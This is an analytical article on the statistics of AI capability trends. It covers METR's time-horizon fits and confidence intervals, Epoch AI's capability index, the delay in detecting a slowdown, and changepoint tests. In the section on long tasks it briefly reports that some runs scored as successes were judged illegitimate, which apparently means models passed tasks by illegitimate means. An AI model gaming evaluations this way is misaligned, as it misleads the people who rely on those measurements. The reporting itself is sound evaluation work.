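When *t* equals *h*, the odds of success are even, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* sets how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the odds are four to one, or *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). METR chooses the *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a family of one. The calculation does not use release dates, as *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out, so the method does not assume an exponential trend.

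METR computes the confidence interval with a three-level bootstrap. It draws families of similar tasks at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then redraws tasks within each chosen family, and attempts within each task, in the same way. It refits the curve to the resampled data, records the new horizon, and repeats the procedure many times. The interval covers the middle 95% of these horizons. Redrawing whole families accounts for the clustering of similar tasks.

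### Why the interval is often a factor of two each way

In METR's January 2026 estimates, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. GPT-5's was 214 minutes, with an interval from 117 to 480. Intervals this wide are normal for the method, mainly because a model's chance of success falls slowly as tasks get longer.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, shows how slowly the chance of success can fall as tasks get longer. METR estimates its time horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes for 50% success and roughly 70 minutes for 80%, which implies a slope *β* of about 0.6. Doubling the length of a task then lowers the chance of success only from 50% to 40%, so a small error in the success rate causes a large error in the horizon. If the tasks METR happened to choose raised Opus 4.6's success rate on 12-hour tasks from 50% to 60%, and the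 slope stayed the same, the estimated 50% horizon would double to about 24 hours.

An error of that size is easy to make, because only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. With 31 independent tasks, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 9 percentage points. The shorter tasks also help position the curve, so the interval is narrower than it would be without them.

Running the model more often on the same tasks would not narrow the interval much. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that about 60% of the sets of attempts at a task would be all passes or all failures if the attempts were independent, but in METR's data 83% are. Most repeats give the same result as the first attempt, so METR needs more tasks. When it expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31, the upper end of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3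 times the estimate.

The interval leaves out some errors. For example, it treats the human times as exact. When ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in those times, the intervals became 14% wider. The interval also assumes that the logistic curve has the right shape.

### How much the analysis can move one estimate

In March 2026, METR examined how much its results depended on such choices. It focused on Opus 4.6, which then had the longest time horizon and was the most sensitive to these choices.

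| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| As first reported | about 14 h 30 min |
| As published after a correction to the fit | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as solved | about 9 h |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusted for noise in the task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

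The first row, from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, predates a correction that METR made on 3 March. Until then, METR had fitted its curves with a penalty on steep slopes, called regularization, which made every curve a little too shallow. This tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier models.

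In the third row, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its 50% horizon fell by three hours even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very easy tasks, but models occasionally fail them. A failure that the curve gave a probability of 0.1% adds about ten times as much to the fitting loss as a failure on a task at the horizon. The best fit therefore has a shallower slope, which makes those failures less improbable but also moves the 50% crossing to longer tasks. Few tasks are longer than 12 hours, so the data do little to limit this shift. The easy failures had the opposite effect on the 80% horizon, which almost doubled when METR removed them.

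METR also tried about ten other ways of relating success to task length. Some allow a small chance of failure on even the easiest task, some use a differently shaped S-curve, and some smooth the data without assuming a formula. For Opus 4.6, the task lengths estimated by the reasonable versions differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%. To compare the versions, METR repeatedly left out one family of tasks, refitted the curve and predicted the results on the missing family. The version with a single slope for all models predicted best, so estimating a separate slope for each model seems to add more noise than information.

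Nguyen and Fithian dropped the assumption that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Across 26 AI models, they found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were about equally hard for AI. Their two alternative statistical models had lower prediction error than the shared-slope model on all 12 of their measures. The improvement came largely from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of those models' new horizon estimates fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. Older points on the trend can therefore be wrong by more than their error bars, even when the test had plenty of tasks at the right length.

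Leaving out 34 tasks with public statements and solutions made the largest difference of any single check. It changed the 50% horizon by 5% to 10% for most models, but cut Opus 4.6's by 40%. Almost all of that drop came from the RE-Bench tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded 0% to 50% of the time, and Opus 4.6 succeeded 86% to 100% of the time. RE-Bench consists of optimisation problems, which Opus 4.6 seems to be especially good at. Having seen the tasks in training could also explain the improvement, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. METR interprets the result as showing that a few tasks can have a large effect on a horizon.

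Noise in the task lengths is harder to deal with. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts come within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest tasks probably rank so high partly because their times were overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Capping every task at eight hours lowers recent horizons by 10% to 15%. METR also used SIMEX, a method that adds artificial noise to the task lengths, measures how the horizon responds, and extrapolates back to zero noise. This gives the 36% reduction in the table, but METR says it cannot rule out a reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%.

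METR concludes that reasonable alternatives mostly keep the estimates inside the published intervals, and that the choice of tasks is still the largest source of uncertainty. But most of the alternatives for Opus 4.6 lower its horizon, whereas random error would shift it in both directions. Someone who assumes the truth is equally likely to lie above or below the estimate will be too optimistic about the newest models.

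### What happens at the end of the task suite

To estimate a model's horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks that it usually passes. METR already had few tasks that Opus 4.6 usually failed. The model's fitted curve gives it a 37% chance of success on a 30-hour task, and METR has no tasks longer than that to check the rest of the curve. A model with a horizon above 30 hours would pass more than half of the tasks at every length in the suite, so METR could estimate its horizon only by extrapolating.

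METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, to its chart on 8 May 2026, the day it posted its warning about measurements above 16 hours. In that range the chart can show that a model is very capable, but not how capable. If two successive models both land there, the size of the gap between them is not evidence of a slowdown or a speed-up. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR's original chart ended with Mythos. METR did report on a later model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but Metavert notes that the report gives no 80% horizon.

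Long tasks are also harder to score and to time. Metavert reports that METR found at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. If a model appears to pass 60% of the tasks at some length and reviewers reject 16% of those passes, its success rate drops to about 50%. With a slope like Opus 4.6's, that halves the horizon. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in the suite that take eight hours or more.

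In the title of METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The update includes longer tasks and more open-ended ones, Newsroom America reports. In one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the results useful. Such tasks let METR measure stronger models on a wider range of work, but they rely on human judgement instead of an automatic pass or fail, so differences between graders become a new source of noise.

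### Why a trend can be firmer than its points

A shared error leaves the slope of a trend unchanged because, on a logarithmic scale, an estimated horizon is the sum of three parts:

log₂(estimate) = log₂(true horizon) + u + e

Here *u* is the error from the shared set of tasks, and *e* is the error specific to one model. Subtracting one model's estimate from another's removes *u*. For example, METR thinks its contractors probably take longer than professionals who already know a project. If that makes every task look 50% longer than it should, every horizon is 50% too high, but the doubling time is the same. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, again with little effect on the doubling time.

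The published intervals do not show this cancellation, because METR runs the bootstrap separately for each model. Suppose two models each have an interval that extends a factor of two either way. The interval for the ratio of their horizons would extend a factor of about 2.7 either way if their errors were independent, and about 1.7 if the errors had a correlation of 0.7. A better method would draw one artificial set of tasks in each round, refit every model to it, and record the ratios or the slope.

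When METR changed its evaluation software, it tested OpenAI's o3 on the same tasks with both versions. The horizon was 94 minutes with the old software (interval 49 to 171) and 78 minutes with the new (39 to 150). The intervals mostly overlap, but a paired, task-by-task comparison showed that o3 did significantly better with the old software.

The cancellation is only partial, because the tasks that determine a horizon differ between weak and strong models. GPT-4's horizon depends mostly on tasks that take a few minutes, and Opus 4.6's on tasks that take many hours. When METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. GPT-5's estimate rose by 55%, from about 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, and Opus 4.5's rose by 11%. These changes made the trend steeper, shortening the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

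These errors matter less over a longer trend. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in March 2023, so Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 is about 7.7 doublings longer. Using only the private tasks for Opus 4.6 reduces this to 6.9 doublings, which makes the average pace about 10% slower. Most models' horizons barely change when only private tasks are used, but the effect on the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is large. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6's was about 2.4 times as long on all the tasks but only about 1.4 times as long on the private ones, which cuts the apparent pace by more than half. Whether progress between these two models looks fast or ordinary therefore depends on a handful of RE-Bench tasks.

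Noise in the task lengths also mainly affects the most recent points. METR estimates that it had no substantial effect on 50% horizons before Opus 4.5. If it inflates the latest points, the measured trend is too steep at the end, which could hide a slowdown that began there.

### How the ECI is fitted and revised

The Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't base its scale on how long tasks take humans. Nguyen and Fithian note that this lets Epoch AI combine many benchmarks but makes the index harder to interpret. The benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every model's capability *C* and every benchmark's difficulty *D* changes none of the predicted scores, so the zero point is a convention, as is the size of a unit.

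If a benchmark's difficulty and steepness were known exactly, the error in a model's capability would follow from the error in its score. Near a score of *p*, one extra index point raises the expected score by *a* × *p*(1 − *p*), where *a* is the benchmark's steepness. Dividing the standard error of the score by this amount gives

SE(C) = 1 / (a √(n p(1 − p)))

GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano are about three index points apart and score 19% and 8% on FrontierMath, which implies a steepness of roughly 1/3. With that value and 100 questions, the standard error is 0.6 index points for a model that scores 50%, 1.4 for one that scores 95%, and 3.0 for one that scores 99%. At 14 points a year, 3.0 points is about 11 weeks of progress, so the index's precision depends on having benchmarks that the best models have not saturated.

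Using several benchmarks shrinks this sampling error, but leaves another that is probably larger. The index assumes that one number describes a model's ability, but models are better at some things than others. A model that is especially good at programming will get a higher value if most of its available scores come from programming tests. Estimating this error requires resampling whole benchmarks, refitting the index each time, and measuring how much each model's value changes. The procedure is like METR's bootstrap, with benchmarks in place of task families. The values of models with only a few scores will usually change the most.

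Epoch AI fits all the models and benchmarks together, so new results can change old scores. Suppose an early model's score rests mainly on one benchmark, and newer models that do well elsewhere score lower on that benchmark than the index predicted. The fit will then treat the benchmark as harder, so its *D* rises. The early model's *C* rises with it, although nobody has tested that model again. Raising the older models' scores makes recent progress look slower. All the points in a trend should come from the same edition of the index, because the difference between a new model's score and an older model's score from last year's edition may be due to the revision.

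## How long would a real slowdown take to show?

Suppose progress on the ECI slows from 15 points a year to 7.5. After a month, the newest model scores about 0.6 points lower than it would have at the old pace, and after three months about 1.9 points lower. Models often score a point or two above or below the trend anyway, so a shortfall this small is hard to distinguish from ordinary scatter. The shortfall keeps growing while the scatter stays the same, so a lasting slowdown eventually becomes visible. The time this takes is called the detection delay, and an analyst can estimate it in advance from the size of the slowdown, the amount of scatter and the number of models that arrive each year.

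### The standard error of a slope

Let *n* models come out after the change, spaced *g* years apart. Each scores what a straight line predicts, plus an independent error with standard deviation *σ*. The analyst fits a line by least squares, which makes the sum of the squared distances between points and line as small as possible. The slope of that line is a weighted sum of the scores. If *t_i* is the release date of model *i* and *t̄* is the average date, the weight on that model's score is

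(t_i − t̄) / S, where S = Σ (t_i − t̄)²

Models at either end of the period get the largest weights, and models near the middle get almost none. The errors enter the slope with the same weights, so its variance is *σ*² times the sum of the squared weights:

Var(slope) = σ² × S / S² = σ² / S

For equally spaced models, *S* equals *g*²*n*(*n*² − 1)/12. Six models, for instance, lie 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 gaps on either side of the middle, and the squares of those six distances add up to 17.5, which is 6 × 35/12. If *r* models arrive each year, the gap is 1/*r*, and the standard error becomes

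SE(slope) = σ r √(12 / (n(n² − 1)))

The standard error of the fitted slope shrinks quickly as models accumulate, because each new model adds a data point and extends the period the data cover. Going from four models to eight at the same release rate cuts it to about a third, whereas doubling the questions on a test cuts the error of a score by only 30%.

The analyst declares a slowdown if the new slope is at least 1.645 standard errors below the old pace. This is a one-sided 5% test, so steady progress would trigger it one time in twenty. To trigger it 80% of the time when the slowdown is real, the true slope has to lie another 0.84 standard errors lower. The drop in pace, *δ*, must therefore be at least 2.49 standard errors, which means

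n(n² − 1) ≥ 12 × 2.49² × (σ r / δ)²

The smallest whole *n* that satisfies this is the number of models needed, and *n*/*r* is the delay in years.

### Two worked cases

Epoch AI estimates a pace of 15 ECI points a year for the period after April 2024. If that pace halves, *δ* is 7.5. With noise of 1.5 points and seven record-setting models a year, *σr*/*δ* is 1.4 and the right-hand side is 145. Five models give 5 × 24 = 120, which is too low, and six give 210, so the analyst needs six models, which take about ten months to arrive.

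If time horizons double three times a year, close to METR's estimate of one doubling every 131 days, a slowdown by half would reduce the rate to 1.5. With noise of half a doubling and six measured models a year, the right-hand side is 297. The left-hand side is 210 for six models and 336 for seven, so the analyst needs seven models, or 14 months of data.

Both delays fall if the analyst knows when the slowdown began and what level the series had reached at that moment. The new line then has a fixed starting point, and only its slope is unknown. The standard error becomes

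SE(slope) = σ r √(6 / (n(n + 1)(2n + 1)))

Three models are now enough on the ECI and four on time horizons, which cuts the delays to five and eight months.

This shortcut is risky because the level can shift on its own. With three models spaced a seventh of a year apart, a one-off setback of 2.5 ECI points produces the same fitted slope as a slowdown of 7.5 points a year. The analyst would report that the pace had halved when progress had dropped once and then continued at its old rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives an example of a level shift, in the upward direction. It finds that the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, shows up as both a one-off jump in ability and a trend two to three times steeper. An analyst who allows for a jump has to estimate the level too, and needs six models again.

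### Do the noise values fit the published series?

Epoch AI publishes the ECI's records with a trend line through those of the reasoning era, which rises by 14 points a year. These are the values in its data of 1 September 2026, with each model's distance from that line and the number of days until another model beat it:

| Model | Released | ECI | Distance from trend | Days as record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
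| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | 136.6 | −0.7 | 96 |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.7 | +1.6 | 104 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 Mar 2025 | 144.6 | −0.4 | 16 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.1 | +1.4 | 55 |
| o3-pro | 10 Jun 2025 | 147.5 | −0.3 | 58 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.0 | −0.1 | 61 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.3 | −2.1 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.1 | −1.0 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 155.1 | +0.1 | 56 |
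| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 156.2 | −0.9 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | 158.6 | +0.3 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.7 | +1.6 | 47 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 162.5 | +0.5 | 65 or more |

Models set twelve new records in the 21 months after o1-mini, or about seven a year. The distances have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, a little less than the assumed 1.5. If the noise were 1.2 points, five models would be enough. But 1.2 is probably too low for a single model, because a model that scores unluckily tends not to set a record and so isn't on the list. Epoch AI's 90% intervals imply standard errors from about 0.9 points for o1 to about 2 for Claude Fable 5, though neighbouring models share some of that error.

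The same table contains an apparent slowdown that later reversed. From o3 in April 2025 to GPT-5 Pro in October, four records in a row rose at a fitted rate of only 7.7 points a year, about half the long-run pace. Assuming noise of 1.5 points, the standard error on that slope was 4.2, so the apparent drop of 6.5 points a year was about 1.5 standard errors, just short of the 1.645 needed. Over the next six and a half months the record rose by 11.4 points, a pace of 21 a year. The window began with a model 1.4 points above the trend line and ended with one 2.1 points below it, and choosing a window because it looks flat tends to select such end points.

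METR's published time-horizon intervals support the assumed noise for most models. They usually extend a factor of two either way, which corresponds to a standard error of about half a doubling, and the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 gives 0.54. The newest estimates are noisier. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, which implies a standard error of about 0.95 doublings. If every model were that uncertain, the analyst would need 11 models and 22 months to detect the slowdown.

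Some of that error is shared between models and cancels out when estimating a slope. If the errors of any two models had a correlation of 0.7, the part specific to each would be 0.27 doublings, and five models would be enough. But the 0.27 leaves out real differences between models, which also scatter points around the trend, so half a doubling is a reasonable middle value. The assumption of six measured models a year is weaker. Models beyond the 16-hour limit of METR's original suite add no usable points, so the suite could never show a slowdown among them.

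### What the sums take for granted

Both calculations treat the old pace as known exactly. An analyst who estimated it from a stretch no longer than the new one would need seven models on the ECI and nine on time horizons. If the analyst had 13 earlier records for estimating the old pace, six new models would still be enough on the ECI.

The power calculations also assume that the noise level is known. If the analyst had to estimate it from the six new ECI models alone, the test would need a stricter threshold to keep false alarms at 5%, and its power would fall from 91% to slightly under 80%.

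Finally, they assume a single test for a break, with the dates of both the test and the break fixed in advance. But people who follow AI look at the chart whenever a model comes out. Seven independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false alarm 30% of the time. If the tests reuse most of the same data, that chance is lower but still above 5%. Searching for the break date as well adds more false alarms, and there are separate tests designed for that.

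### Why quieter data help less than one might hope

For more than a few models, *n*(*n*² − 1) is close to *n*³. Putting *n* = *rT* into the condition above, where *T* is the delay in years, gives

T ≈ (12 × 2.49² × σ² / (δ² r))^(1/3)

The delay is proportional to the noise raised to the power 2/3, so halving the noise cuts the delay by about 37%. Halving the delay by reducing noise alone would require cutting the noise by almost two thirds.

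If question sampling were the only source of noise, halving the delay in detecting a slowdown would take eight times as many questions. But some models also sit above the trend because their developers spent more on them or because their strengths suit the benchmarks, and adding questions will not remove that noise.

The number of models matters even less. Twice as many a year cuts the delay by about 21%, and it takes eight times as many to halve it. The size of the slowdown matters as much as the noise does: a slowdown half as large takes about 59% longer to detect. With whole numbers of models, the formula gives these delays:

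| Case | Models needed | Delay | Models needed if break date and level are known | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, pace halved | 6 | 10 months | 3 | 5 months |
| ECI, pace down by a quarter | 9 | 15 months | 5 | 9 months |
| ECI, pace halved, half the noise | 4 | 7 months | 2 | 3 months |
| Time horizon, pace halved | 7 | 14 months | 4 | 8 months |
| Time horizon, pace down by a quarter | 11 | 22 months | 7 | 14 months |
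| Time horizon, pace halved, half the noise | 5 | 10 months | 3 | 6 months |

If the growth rate of time horizons fell by a quarter, the slowdown would take almost two years to detect. This is modest compared with the slowdowns people argue about in public, but it would lengthen the doubling time from four months to more than five. After three years, time horizons would be more than two doublings behind where the original pace would have put them.

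Errors that persist from one model to the next can also delay detection and cause more false alarms. For example, one company may release several models in a row that suit the same benchmarks, so they all land on the same side of the trend line. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5 that fades with distance, the variance of a slope fitted to six models rises by nearly 40%. Six models are still just enough to detect a slowdown on the ECI, but time horizons need eight instead of seven. Over a long series, the variance approaches three times its usual value and the delay grows by about 44%. With six models, an analyst who ignores the correlation will raise false alarms about 8% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

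### What happens when only records count

Most trend lines use record-setting models because companies also release many small, cheap models that were never meant to extend the frontier. The scores of those models reveal little about how fast the frontier is moving. Of the more than fifty models in Epoch AI's table released between January and mid-August 2026, four set a record. But a series of records behaves differently from a series of ordinary measurements.

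The frontier, meaning the best score so far, stays flat between records, so a chart that ends today nearly always ends with a flat stretch. A lucky score makes that stretch longer. If a model lands 3 points above a trend that rises by 15 points a year, the trend needs about ten weeks to catch up, and during that time an equally good or slightly better model may fail to set a record.

Suppose that seven leading models arrive each year and progress is steady. Each should beat the one before by about 2.1 points, but with noise of 1.5 points in each score, the newer one will score lower about 16% of the time. If the pace halves, that rises to 31%. Because a lower score is about twice as likely after a halving, seeing one should raise an observer's estimate of the chance of a slowdown from 10% to only about 18%.

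Records are also biased upward, because the top scorer among several similar models has usually benefited from luck as well as ability. If two equally capable models have independent errors, the higher of their scores is on average 0.56 standard deviations above their true level. With five models, it is 1.16 above. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, these biases are 0.8 and 1.7 points. A constant bias raises the whole line without changing its slope. But if the number of contenders grows from one to five over a year, the record gains an extra 1.7 points that year, more than a tenth of the normal pace, without any improvement in the models. If companies stop competing or release models less often, the bias shrinks and the record rises more slowly, which would look like a slowdown.

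GPT-4's lead is the most extreme example of a long flat stretch. It topped the ECI from March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has since changed hands 17 times, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. Claude 3 Opus may not really have been ahead, since it stands at 126.5 in the September data and GPT-4 at 126.2, and Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 120.8 to 130.1. But a lucky score does not explain why GPT-4 led for so long. If it had scored two points lower, it would still have led for ten months, until a version of GPT-4 Turbo that Epoch AI dates to January 2024, and if it had scored two points higher, it would have led for 14 months, until GPT-4o.

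In February 2024, the frontier had barely moved since GPT-4, because companies had gone most of a year without releasing a clearly better model. Someone who concluded that the trend had slowed would have been wrong, since o1 stood 16 points higher by December. A test for a change of slope could not have shown whether the trend had slowed, because the year contained no new records to fit a line to.

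A long gap between records is not a reliable sign of slow progress. After GPT-4, the three longest completed stays at the top belonged to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (84 days), o1-mini and o1. They ran one after another from June 2024 to March 2025, yet the record rose by 14.6 points in that time, or nearly 19 a year, because the few models that beat it did so by large margins.

A slowdown also reduces the data available to detect it. The ECI calculation assumed that seven records a year would keep arriving after the pace halved. If only five arrived each year, the analyst would need five records to detect the slowdown, which would take twelve months instead of ten. If progress stopped, the only new records would come from lucky scores. Analysts can address this by including every serious attempt at the frontier, whether or not it sets a record, as Epoch AI did in one of the four ways it prepared the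 data for its search for a break.

Epoch AI's September table ends with a flat stretch of this kind. Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, was not beaten by any model released through 13 August. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 came within 1.5 points of it, and both were about 2 points below the trend line, inside the 90% range that Epoch AI predicted for the next record. By November, according to the website Globaia, Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the record to 174. Epoch AI's September trend line, extended to mid-November, gives 168, with a 90% range of 164 to 174.

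The apparent sharp acceleration may partly reflect a change in the index, since the new value comes from a later edition. Both editions fix Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but GPT-4 fell from 126 to 122 between them. The refit doubled the gap between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it may have stretched the top of the scale too. Even if the whole jump is real, one model is not enough to tell whether it was a one-off or the start of a steeper trend.

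### What simulations of an acceleration found

The formulas so far assume a clean series of capability scores, but in practice analysts have to estimate those scores from patchy benchmark results. Ho and colleagues tested the whole process on invented data, where they knew the right answer. They generated hundreds of artificial models whose ability rose by 0.55 units a year (on an earlier version of the ECI scale) until a set date, then two, four or eight times as fast. They also generated 30 benchmarks of rising difficulty, scored each model on a random quarter of them, and discarded scores below 5% or above 95%. They then estimated every model's ability from the remaining scores, as the ECI does, and fitted two joined straight lines to the frontier models, choosing the join that best fit the data. If the ratio of the second slope to the first exceeded a set threshold, they counted this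 as an acceleration.

With a typical amount of noise and all models speeding up, the method detected a doubling within two to three months. Noise affected detection time the most. Raising it eightfold, from half the baseline to four times the baseline, made detection take 4.1 times as long on average, close to the factor of 4 that the two-thirds rule predicts. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference. Detection was 27% faster when all the models sped up than when only a quarter did.

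When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, the method falsely reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. They conclude that it is useful for flagging a possible change that other evidence should then confirm. Tolerating that many false alarms is part of why detection was quick. In the formula for the delay, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 38% shortens the wait by about 40%.

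The noise in the simulation was realistic. Its baseline of 0.05 units is about 33 days of progress at the simulated pace, and 1.5 points on the ECI is about 37 days. But the simulation had many more competitive models than the real industry does. In the example that Ho and colleagues describe, 60 models a year all scatter around the same rising line, whereas dozens of real releases fall far below it. If all 60 counted, the formula would put the delay for a doubling at under three months, even with a strict 5% test. With seven a year, it gives a delay of four models, or seven months. The method fitted its lines only to frontier models, so it used fewer than 60, but records still come much faster in the simulation than in reality because every simulated model is competitive. The paper's equation for the artificial data also applies random noise only to models released before the change. If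 the code does the same, the later models lay exactly on the new line, which made the change easier to detect than it would be with real models.

Ho and colleagues did not simulate a slowdown, and their two to three months is too optimistic for one on the real ECI. Doubling a rate of 15 points a year adds 15, whereas halving it removes only 7.5, and a change half as large takes about 59% longer to detect. That alone would lengthen their estimate to roughly three to five months. A slowdown also produces fewer records. After an acceleration, nearly every new contender beats the old record and joins the series. After a slowdown, contenders keep failing to beat an earlier score that was high by chance, so the series gains little new data. The ten months calculated above is a closer estimate and may still be too short.

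On real data, the same method found a break in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The ratio of 1.95 was just under the threshold of 2 that Ho and colleagues had set, so the method did not count the change as an acceleration, though Epoch AI elsewhere calls it a near doubling. Ho and colleagues also extended the trend as it stood at the start of September 2024, days before the first reasoning models came out. The extended trend only slightly underestimated the following year's models, even though the change of pace was one of the clearest in the record.

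METR's study of Anthropic shows a real change becoming visible over about a year. Globaia reports that Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on the company's own version of the index before October 2025, and about 29 afterwards. The estimated ratio between the two rates grew as data arrived. According to thezvi, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives 1.7 from the documentation for Haiku 5.5, and attributes METR's higher figure of 1.9 to newer, unreleased models. Adding other companies' models lowers the ratio to 1.4.

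METR also warns, according to Infobae, that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the speed-up look larger than it is. The choice of baseline will matter just as much for a slowdown. If Anthropic's pace fell from 29 points a year to 20, that would be a slowdown compared with 2026 but still an acceleration compared with 2024. A halving is easier to detect when the pace is faster, because it removes more points. With the same noise and the same seven models a year, a halving from 29 would take four models and about seven months to show, while a halving from 15 would take six models and ten months.

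## Can statistical tests find the date at which a trend changed?

The delay calculations assumed that the analyst knows when a slowdown began, but usually nobody does. People see a place where the chart seems to bend and ask whether the bend is real. Statisticians have worked on this problem since the 1950s, mostly for factory output and economic series, under the names "structural break" and "changepoint". A changepoint is a date at which the level or slope of a series changes.

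### Testing a date chosen in advance

The simplest case is a date picked before looking at the data, such as the release of the first reasoning models. The analyst fits the series twice, once with a single straight line and once with two lines that join at the chosen date *τ*:

y = a + b t + c × max(0, t − τ)

The slope is *b* before the join and *b* + *c* after it, so a negative *c* is a slowdown. The broken line always fits at least as well, because it can copy the straight one by setting *c* to zero. The test is whether it fits better by more than chance would explain. Let RSS be the sum of squared distances between the points and the fitted line, with subscript 0 for the single line and 1 for the broken one. For *n* points,

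F = (RSS₀ − RSS₁) / (RSS₁ / (n − 3))

The numerator of *F* is the improvement in fit from one extra parameter, and the denominator is the noise variance left after fitting all three parameters. If the trend is straight, *F* is usually around 1 and, with many data points, exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time.

The economist Gregory Chow published the best-known version of this test in 1960. It fits two separate lines, which need not meet, so it allows for a jump in level as well as a new slope. The jump requires a second extra parameter, which makes the estimates considerably less precise on a short series, as it did for the analyst who had to estimate the level after a break.

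### Searching for the date

An analyst who tries many dates and keeps the best one is running many tests. Take an invented series in which progress is perfectly steady. Eleven models arrive two months apart, each truly 2.5 points better than the last (15 points a year), and each score has noise with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. One possible set of scores is

137.7, 142.7, 143.7, 148.7, 149.9, 154.8, 155.6, 159.0, 159.1, 163.4, 162.9

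When two joined lines are fitted to the series, with the join at each of the middle seven models in turn, the fit is best with the join at the sixth. The pace appears to fall 40% there, from 19.2 points a year to 11.4. The *F* statistic is 9.4, which would give a p-value of 0.016 if the date had been chosen in advance. An article about this series could report a statistically significant slowdown and its date, even though the data contain no slowdown.

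Searching for the best date makes the p-value too small. If the trend is straight, a test at one date fixed in advance gives a false alarm 5% of the time, but the best of these seven dates gives one about 15% of the time. The rate is well below 35% because neighbouring dates give nearly the same fit. A bound that goes back to the statistician Harold Hotelling corrects for the search and raises the p-value for the best date from 0.016 to about 0.06. The example is therefore an unlucky draw, but steady progress would produce a break at least this strong in about one of every 17 series.

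The estimated date is also much less certain than the single best fit suggests. In the example, the fixed-date test is significant at every model from the fifth to the eighth, a span of six months. For a break near the middle of a series, the standard error of the estimated date is about 4*σ*/(*δ*√*n*), where *σ* is the noise and *δ* the change in slope. If the ECI's pace halved from 15 points a year, with noise of 1.5 points and 13 models, the standard error would be nearly three months and a 95% interval would span about 10 or 11 months.

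In 1993 Donald Andrews worked out the critical values for a test that searches for the date of a break. When the analyst searches the middle 70% of the series for a change in one coefficient, the 5% threshold for *F* rises from 3.84 to 8.68. His tables assume that the explanatory variables have no trend, so they don't apply to a line fitted against time. For two joined lines the threshold is lower, about 6.4, because moving the join slightly changes the fit only slightly. In practice an analyst can calibrate the test by simulating thousands of series with an unchanging trend and the same dates and noise, running the same search on each, and counting how often the strongest break is at least as strong as the one found in the real data.

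Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the method in 1998 to several breaks at unknown dates. Their procedure finds the best set of dates for one break, then two, and so on, and tests at each step whether one more break is justified. It requires a minimum number of points in each segment, which limits its use here. The ECI had only 13 record-setting models from September 2024 to June 2026, so even two breaks would leave about four models per segment.

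### Charging for extra parameters

Another approach is to compare the two fits with a score that charges for complexity. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, is

BIC = n ln(RSS / n) + k ln n

Here *k* is the number of parameters, and the lower score is better. A straight line has two parameters, while the joined lines have four, including the date of the break, which counts because the analyst searched for it. The invented series has no break, but breaking the line lowers the first term by 8.5 and raises the second by 4.8, so the BIC is 3.7 lower for the joined lines. Exponentiating half of that difference gives a rough Bayes factor of about 6, meaning that the data are about six times more probable under the joined lines than under the straight line.

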